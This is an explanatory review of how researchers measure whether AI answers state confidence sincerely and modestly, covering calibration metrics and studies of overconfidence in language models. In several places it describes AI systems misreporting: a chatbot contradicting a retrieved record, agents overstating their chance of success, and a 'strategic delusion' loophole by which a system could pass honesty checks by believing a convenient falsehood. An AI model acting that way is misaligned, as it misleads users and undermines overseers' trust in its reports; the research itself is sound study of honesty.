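# Sincerity and modesty in AI answers: checking stated confidence against internal results and actual reliability

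## What sincerity and modesty require of an answer

Sincerity and modesty are two criteria for judging an AI system's answers. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An answer is sincere when its claims and stated confidence agree with the system's internal results, which are anything the system computed, retrieved or represented on the way to the answer. An answer is modest when its stated confidence is appropriate to how often the system is right.

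Insincerity and immodesty don't show in an answer's wording. If a shop's chatbot looks up an order, finds a delivery date of Thursday and tells the customer Tuesday, the reply is insincere. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that has no access to any shipping database but, when asked when a package will arrive, answers three to five business days. Nothing the model retrieved contradicts that reply, but it is immodest because it expresses more confidence than the model's information supports. Too much hedging is also a failure of modesty. A model that adds "I could be mistaken" to every answer and is right 99 times in 100 gives readers a poor guide to its reliability.

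### Stated confidence, intrinsic confidence and accuracy

Stated confidence is the certainty an answer conveys, as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words ("probably"). Researchers score wording for decisiveness, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging by the language alone. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over a group of questions. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of the model's own certainty, and it must be based on something other than the model's description of itself.

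A language model operates on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate the process with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. A program might pick "David" at random, weighted by these probabilities, then add it to the text and run the model again. The next pick might be "Fincher". To compute the probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which revises them based on the other tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

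Researchers can estimate a model's certainty in several ways. They can ask it whether it is true or false that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and read off the probability of the token "True". They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off hidden states. Or they can ask who directed the film many times and count the answers. If 95 runs in 100 name Fincher, the estimate is about 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is about 40%. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) formalize this count by defining intrinsic confidence in an answer as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. "1961" and "August 4, 1961" do not contradict each other as dates of birth, so they count as agreement. Token probabilities don't account for this, because they attach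 to strings of text and the same claim can be written as many different strings.

The count depends on a setting called temperature. Before drawing each token, the model divides its raw scores by the temperature, so a low value concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens and a high value spreads it out. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. It produces the more likely answer about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 55% at temperature 2, though the model itself is unchanged. Keeling and Street suggest that the least distorting choice is to use temperature 1, the usual value in training, and draw from the whole vocabulary. They add that, even at these settings, nobody has a good account of why the spread of answers should track a model's confidence. Settings vary between studies. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement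 Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers per question at temperature 0.8.

A model's stated confidence depends on how it is asked for, so a finding based on one format may not hold for others. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The formats ranked the answers differently, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.25 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship), which suggests that they don't all measure the same quantity. Most numerical replies were 90 or above, yet the model still chose to pass in about a quarter of those cases.

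### Why one number can satisfy one criterion and fail the other

Suppose a model is asked who directed an obscure film, and its repeated answers agree 60% of the time. Suppose also that answers with this much agreement are right 40% of the time. The model could word its answer in several ways.

| Stated confidence | Distance from intrinsic confidence (60%) | Distance from accuracy (40%) | Result |
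|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35 points | 55 points | Neither sincere nor modest |
| 60% | 0 points | 20 points | Sincere but immodest |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points | Misses both, by less |
| 40% | 20 points | 0 points | Modest but insincere |

A stated confidence of 40% best serves a user who wants only to know how far to trust the answer, but its insincerity still matters, partly because of where the figure comes from. It does not reflect the model's certainty about this question, so it must come from elsewhere, perhaps from a correction that a developer fitted to past results. Such a correction is reliable only while new questions resemble the old ones. Keeling and Street quote a related warning from Stephanie Lin and her co-authors, who noted in 2022 that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

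Simple arithmetic connects the three quantities. For any group of answers, let S be the average stated confidence, I the average intrinsic confidence and A the share that are right. Then

|S − A| ≤ |S − I| + |I − A|

By the triangle inequality, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is at most the gap between stated and intrinsic confidence plus the gap between intrinsic confidence and accuracy. Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 40%. If it states 95%, the two gaps add up (35 + 20 = 55 points), and it is as overconfident as the bound allows. If it states 40%, the two gaps cancel and its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

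A model is therefore modest if it reports its intrinsic confidence exactly and that confidence matches its accuracy. The inequality also separates two sources of overconfidence that need different fixes: how the model reports its certainty, and the certainty itself. Yona and colleagues consider the reporting problem more tractable. To report its certainty, a model need only match its words to its internal state, whereas to remove its errors it would have to get the facts about the world right. No wording can match both figures in the example above, because the intrinsic confidence and the accuracy are 20 points apart, so any single stated confidence misses them by at least 20 points in total.

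The inequality concerns averages, which can hide errors in individual answers. If a model states 90% on answers where its intrinsic confidence is 50%, and 50% on equally many answers where it is 90%, S and I are both 70%, even though stated and intrinsic confidence differ by 40 points on every answer. Checks of sincerity therefore compare the two for each answer. Checks of modesty need a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and the result depends on the group chosen. For example, a model that always states 70%, and is right 90% of the time on films and 50% of the time on medicines, looks modest over an even mixture of the two but is overconfident on medicines.

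### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Three scores recur in the literature, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents all three. They can be computed from a small data set, such as one in which a model gives ten answers at a confidence of 0.9, seven of them right, and ten at 0.6, five of them right.

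Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the two groups are the same size and their gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The squared differences for the twenty answers sum to 5.1, which gives a score of 0.255.

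AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The model has 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which make 96 pairs. In 35 pairs, the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. Another 46 pairs are ties, which count as 23. The AUROC is therefore (35 + 23) / 96, or about 0.60.

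Comparing two alternative models on the same twenty answers shows what improves the scores. One states the overall accuracy, 0.6, as its confidence in every answer. The other keeps the original two groups but corrects their stated confidence to 0.7 and 0.5.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
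| 0.7 and 0.5 (corrected) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The constant is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a reader no reason to trust one answer over another. It still has a better Brier score than the original. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. The Brier score equals squared calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the answers are right. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the separate groups is from the overall accuracy. For the original model, the sum is 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. The constant has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.240, and lower is better.

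Real systems show the same pattern. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on the 842 questions that had all three, after rescaling the signals to fit each model and task. Verbal confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers. But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The verbal figures mostly stayed close to the average accuracy, like the forecasts of someone who predicts the usual weather every day. The models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the comparison covers only 10 of the study's 30 pairings of model and task, so the exact ratio may not hold for other models or tasks. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a starker case in a model that answers questions about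 images. On clean images, charts of confidence against accuracy looked alike for stated and internal confidence, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence.

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. When Ghosh and colleagues moved from 15 groups to 10, the ECE of their hidden-state probe fell from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same answers. AUROC needs no grouping, but it depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score a perfect 1. A check of modesty therefore needs both kinds of measure. Yona and colleagues estimate the effect of weak discrimination in a simulation with near-perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the simulated model had to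 discard 52% of its correct ones.

### What counts as internal

The easiest internal result to check is a document. If a system retrieved a shipping record, anyone with access to its logs can compare the record with the reply. They can do the same with the output of a calculator or a database query. A reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, is just as readable, but it may not record the computation that produced the answer.

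Repeated answers are less direct evidence. The nineteen extra runs come after the model's first answer, so their agreement supports only an inference about the process that produced it. Hidden states exist when the model gives that answer, but only a probe can read them, and what a probe measures depends on its training. The probe in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) was trained to predict accuracy, and its readings tracked accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.80) even though the prompts never mentioned confidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, and compared it with a simple predictor that used only the words of the question. On factual questions, this predictor did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. A probe can therefore appear to measure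 the model's certainty when it is detecting the question's topic.

Anyone who calls an answer insincere has to say which internal result they are comparing it with, because a statement could match one result and not another. In the Qwen2.5 models, raw verbal confidence had a correlation of just 0.09 with the hidden-state probe, while the probe and the repeated answers agreed moderately in most cases.

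Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Researchers call sincerity about confidence "faithful calibration". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) separates this from ordinary calibration because it compares expressed confidence with intrinsic confidence, regardless of whether the answer is correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a match between expressed confidence and whether the answer was correct, which is much closer to modesty.

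### Whether sincerity needs beliefs

With people, sincerity means saying what one believes. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. Philosophers disagree about whether assertion requires belief or justification. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, put such sentences to 12 language models. The models mostly judged them odd, but accepted them when the speaker in the story was only reading a line aloud from a worksheet. The researchers also described a speaker whose evidence supported a claim she did not believe, and asked which sentences she could say. The models chose the denial of the claim, following her belief over her evidence. Yet they then attributed Moore's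 sentence to her, even though they had just ruled it out. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and do not apply it as a rule for speakers. A model's knowledge of the norm is therefore poor evidence that its own answers follow it.

Whether a model has beliefs to be sincere about is a separate question. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguished honest systems, which state only what they believe, from truthful systems, which state only what is true or very nearly so. Later work relies on this distinction. They preferred truthfulness as a standard for AI because it was unclear what beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the systems of the day, and because a developer could escape an honesty test by building a system too opaque for anyone to ascribe beliefs to. They also described a loophole they called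 strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and stating some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

That objection also applies to sincerity about confidence, even if one drops the word "believe". In the film example, a developer could make the model's stated 95% confidence sincere by training it until its repeated answers agreed 95% of the time, but its accuracy would still be 40%. This is a practical danger because Yona and colleagues cite evidence that the standard training used to turn a raw model into an assistant narrows the range of its answers and makes it more overconfident. Such a model would pass a check of sincerity alone, but comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy would reveal the overconfidence.

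DeVilling avoids the problem of belief in another way. On his functional view, a model that tells a customer "your package arrives Tuesday" makes a claim to knowledge whatever goes on inside it, and the test is whether the assertive force of its words matches the evidence it has. Force well above the evidence is overreach, and force well below it is excessive diffidence. He applies the test to a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 right, but words every reply as a flat "The answer is X". The wording is misleading even though the reported confidence is perfectly calibrated. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and DeVilling concedes that measuring how much evidence supports a claim remains an open problem.

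Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, turn a similar idea into a behavioural test with no claims about internal states. They define epistemic honesty as making claims in proportion to one's justification, and they pose 3,000 questions that a model should be unable to answer, such as questions about invented entities. Composite scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The test is better at exposing overconfidence than needless doubt because nearly all the questions call for restraint. A model that hedged on everything would get full marks on the two parts of the score that measure restraint.

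*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows that a model's output may be only "quasi-assertion", since real assertion seems to involve belief and intention. But an airport announcement informs passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer makes it, so the speaker's beliefs and intentions may play no part in how listeners gain knowledge from the words.

Keeling and Street show that researchers who speak of a model's confidence usually mean it literally. Such researchers want models to be honest about their own states, so imitation would not satisfy them. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but judge the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual measurements might not track such beliefs even if they exist. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, uses a working criterion that treats an answer as a belief when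 the model gives it consistently across related questions. Larger models meet this criterion more often.

Much of the checking does not require settling what it means for a model to believe something. If a model retrieves a record listing Thursday but answers "Tuesday," the answer is insincere on any theory of belief. When the internal result is a degree of confidence, Yona and colleagues interpret "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which requires no theory of mind. On this reading, a statement of confidence is sincere if it correctly predicts the model's consistency. A user can act on that prediction, but it does not show that the answer is true, and an incorrect prediction is not by itself a lie. Even Evans and colleagues, who define an AI lie without reference to belief or intention, require that the statement be a falsehood strongly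 selected for the speaker's benefit.

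## Stated percentages compared with actual accuracy

The most direct check of modesty is to ask a model to answer questions and give its confidence in each answer as a percentage, mark the answers, and compare the percentages with the share that were right. Researchers don't need access to the model's internals, so they can run the check on commercial systems. The result depends on the questions, the marking rule and the wording of the request.

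### How researchers run the check

Researchers start with questions whose answers they can verify and instruct the model to state its confidence when it answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for one of four letters and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) had models reason briefly and then give a probability from 0 to 1 for every option in a multiple-choice question. When the probabilities didn't add up to 1, the researchers divided each by the total. A model that gave four options 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 would have a stated confidence of 0.75 in its first choice.

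Next, a program extracts the answer and the number from each reply. Some replies are unusable, and how researchers handle them affects the result. Michael and colleagues dropped them, along with 54 replies that hedged in words such as "maybe". They kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230 in one set of logic questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept refusals and counted each as a random guess at 25% confidence, because a model that refuses the hard questions would otherwise face an easier test.

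Then the researchers mark the answers. Lettered options are easy to mark, but free text needs a rule about which variants count as the same answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same answers, and in some cases changing the marking rule reversed which looked better. The last step is to compare confidence with accuracy, overall and within bands such as 90–100%, and to compute scores such as ECE and the Brier score.

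### How the wording of the request changes the numbers

Models use only a few of the values on a 0–100 confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

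A coarser scale worked slightly better. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to the model's performance on the questions, with 1 as the ideal. When they replaced the 0–100 scale with a 0–20 scale, the score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 0–5 scale was too coarse and gave the worst separation for every model. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed clustered near the top, although 90 is only three quarters of the way from 60 to 100. This suggests the models were partly repeating familiar numbers instead of using the given scale to express their certainty.

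Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence request, varying the scale and switching between "probability", "certainty" and "confidence". The resulting numbers had a stability of 0.913, compared with 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for the answer instead. In *Look It Up* (2025), two equivalent requests to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet produced scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 over 100 questions. The two requests therefore ranked the answers similarly, but one could still have produced higher numbers throughout.

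Asking a model to consider alternatives seems to improve its calibration. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Miao Xiong and co-authors in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%. The models' calibration error fell when they gave several guesses with a probability for each. Michael and colleagues used a similar request for multiple-choice questions, so their figures might have been worse if they had asked for a single number.

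Researchers often justify asking a model for a percentage by comparing it with token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability in models trained to follow instructions. Kim and Kang show that this comparison can depend on the text that precedes the answer. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only that text when measuring the answer's token probability. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and question set, this changed which measure was better calibrated.

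### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. They report an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The results for each question set, averaged over the 11 models, differ widely.

| Question set | Stated confidence | Right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school admission test, logic | 84% | 59% | +25 |
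| Judging supplied answers, half of them invented | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| College admission test, reading | 82% | 94% | −12 |

If all six sets count equally, stated confidence averages about 80% and accuracy about 73%. A researcher who used only the last two sets would conclude that language models are too modest.

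The models also fell into two groups on the logic questions. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 96% right with an average stated confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right, but their stated confidence averaged 78%. These seven did lower their confidence on questions that were hard for them, but not nearly enough to match their accuracy.

Each model was told that it had written the supplied answers and was asked how likely each one was to be correct. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates averaged 96% when 52% of the answers were right, whereas o3's averaged 54%. The framing may have raised the estimates, since Kim and Kang cite evidence that chat models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

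These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a sixth, *LifeEval*, in which difficulty changes and the task stays the same. A question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. For a guess of age k and a margin of r years, it is

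P = S(k−r) × q(k−r) + … + S(k+r) × q(k+r)

where S(i) is the chance that someone who has reached the stated age survives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. An ordinary question only reveals whether the answer was right. Here, every answer has a known probability of being right, so the researchers can compare it directly with the model's stated confidence.

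With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but their actual probability of being correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and states 80% and 60% confidence. Its confidence is lower on the hard questions, but it is still underconfident by 10 points on the easy ones and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones. Michael and colleagues accept that the overall overconfidence they found is partly due to the difficulty of the questions they chose.

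Reasoning models adjusted their confidence better. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 on this measure and the others 0.73. A model that always stated the same confidence would score about 1 if its guesses were close to the best possible, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996.

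The non-reasoning models also rounded more on LifeEval, where 91.4% of their confidence reports were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. But the reasoning models ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4 still had a low ECE of 0.06. Rounding to the nearest 5% changes a report by at most 2.5 points, so it can't explain gaps of 20 points.

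Some models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in 71% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% from DeepSeek-R1 and 50% from o3. When they removed every reply with any such evidence, overconfidence still grew with difficulty, but at most 45 replies remained from each of those three models. The two Claude reasoning models provide better evidence that memorized tables don't account for the whole advantage. Their replies showed almost no strong evidence of memorization, and their overconfidence rose much more slowly with difficulty than that of most non-reasoning models.

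All five reasoning models date from 2025, and their developers have since released several generations of successors.

### Calibration and accuracy in newer models

ConfidenceBench, built by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 2026. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so models can't have trained on them. A quarter concern physical scenes, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and another group asks for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest should be unanswerable without local knowledge, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times.

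The main measure is the Brier score. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so the table also gives the score each model would get by stating its overall accuracy on every question. For accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a).

| Entrant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
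|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. They give first place to Claude Opus 4.6, but the two Brier scores differ only after the third decimal place. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence that accuracy and calibration can diverge. Their accuracy is almost the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE is more than twice as high, and its Brier score is no better than it would have been with one constant percentage.

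Two models had lower Brier scores than the one human tester, a volunteer who answered all 200 questions in a single session, but the margin of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between runs of either model. The volunteer also had the lowest ECE of any entrant. Compared with giving a constant percentage, varying confidence from question to question reduced the Brier score by half for the volunteer, 44% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, so the conditions were not identical. One person's result also cannot establish how well people in general would do.

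The stronger models showed some underconfidence on the unanswerable questions. They usually stated 25%, as the prompt suggested, but were right considerably more often. The answer options may have contained clues that the models used without raising their stated confidence, but outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

### Questions answered from documents

In ConfidenceBench, a model answers from memory or by reasoning. Many commercial systems search through files, so the model also has to judge whether it has found the right ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models from 2026 on 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. A typical question is whether a fund may add to a position on a given date, which requires the version of the fund's mandate in force on that date, the clause on concentration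 and the fund's current value. Each model searched the files with software tools and returned an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of supporting files.

Sánchez ran every question three times in each of two conditions. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it held the whole collection, including irrelevant files. Since the questions were the same, the difference was in having to find the evidence and deal with the irrelevant files.

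His confidence bands give the following averages, which leave out the few replies that had no number.

| Model | Clean: stated | Clean: right | Buried: stated | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 82.9% | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.8% | 89.4% | 88.2% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 91.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 74.0% |
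| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 99.9% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 72.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.6% | 82.9% | 94.5% | 74.0% |

Sánchez highlights the contrast between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. In the clean condition, all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%. In that band, its confidence averaged about 98% in both conditions, but its accuracy was 83% in the clean condition and 81% in the buried one. Fable 5's confidence in the same band averaged 94.5% in the clean condition, with 94.8% accuracy, and 93.5% in the buried one, with 88.9% accuracy. Fable 5 is therefore better calibrated in this band, but so is GLM-5.3, whose averages are almost the same as Fable 5's. Fable 5 was also overconfident in the 80–89% band, where only about 65% of its answers were right.

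The hard-easy effect appears here too. When Sánchez buried the evidence, accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, and every model's average stated confidence fell by less than its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence fell by less than one point. Some of the drops in accuracy could be due to chance, because 41 questions is a small sample and three runs of the same question aren't independent. After Sánchez removed two defective questions, the drop in accuracy was clearly distinguishable from zero for only two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

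He also gave most of the models an easier quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol again stated 98% on average, and this time it was right 97% of the time. Fable 5 had the same accuracy but stated 89%, so it was less well calibrated. A model that states 98% almost regardless of the question will look modest on any test where it gets nearly everything right, so the chart quiz alone would not reveal the gap on documents.

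The overconfidence on documents is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the marking program rejected some correct answers. For example, it did not recognize that "$8.4M" and "$8.4 million" are the same amount, or that two differently formatted dates were the same. When Sánchez added a few such equivalences, 46 answers, about 3% of the total, changed from wrong to right. An error of that size would not close a 16-point gap unless most of the affected answers came from one model. A broader automated re-marking, which he treats as provisional, lowered the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more from 72% to about 50%. Sánchez, the study's only author, reviewed the marking himself without seeing which model had written each answer.

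### Predicting success before starting

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it begins a task, which would help someone decide whether to delegate the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in the mathematical field of geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for nearly three weeks, and other instances of it reviewed the results. The researchers checked the successes with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, although some of the proofs assumed geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

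After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated probability of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. It did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could use the estimates to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

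The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems because its own estimates for them were high, and such a list will contain many overestimates even if the model's estimates for mathematical problems in general are unbiased. Khaitan and colleagues also set no fixed budget for each problem, so a longer attempt might have solved more. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes and some problems shared a method of proof.

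Models are also overconfident on problems other than open conjectures and on tasks they did not pick. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewer had more information. These differences were not always statistically significant. Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, also report marked overconfidence in many models asked to fill gaps in short formal proofs.

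### Where the number comes from

Even perfect calibration would not show that a model had consulted its own state, because, as Lin and her co-authors warned, it could come from imitation. The model may have learned in training which percentages usually go with which kinds of question. If it learned to say "95%" for easy trivia and "70%" for obscure history, and its accuracy happens to match, its numbers will be calibrated even if its certainty about the particular question had no effect on them.

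*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces stated confidence back to the training examples that influenced it most. Examples that merely contain expressions of confidence often had more influence than examples about the subject of the question, which suggests that models partly imitate the language of certainty. Larger models were no better in this respect.

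Kim and Kang tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the answer it is rating. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it changed when they wrote the same correct answer in another form. Yet when the same models rated their own answers, the average AUROC was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. One explanation is that stated confidence mostly reflects how hard the question looks. The five main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might judge a supplied answer better.

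The stated confidence also doesn't necessarily depend on the reasoning that comes before it. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Replacing the written reasoning with quite different text barely changed the stated confidence. Blocking the model's access to up to 75% of its reasoning lowered confidence modestly, but blocking all of it brought confidence back to its original level or higher. The number therefore can't have been a careful assessment of that text, but it could still have drawn on the question, the image or some other internal signal.

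Comparing percentages with marks cannot distinguish these explanations, because it uses only what the model wrote. To find out whether a number has an internal source, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the number changes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this by copying hidden states from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. This lowers the stated confidence even though the question and answer stay the same.

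## Hedging words compared with repeated answers

Chatbots seldom give a percentage for their confidence unless asked. They convey it in words, by stating a claim flatly or by adding "I think" or "probably". Researchers can check whether those words are sincere by asking the same question repeatedly and comparing the wording with how often the answers agree. This check requires no answer key or access to the model's internals.

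### From an answer to a score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the version of this check that later studies build on. In one of their examples, a model tells a user that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." A second language model, the judge, extracts the reply's two assertions, one about Obama's occupation and one about his birth year, without their hedges. The researchers then ask the original model the same question 20 more times, and the judge decides which of the new answers contradict each assertion. The model's intrinsic confidence in an assertion is one minus the share of new answers that contradict it.

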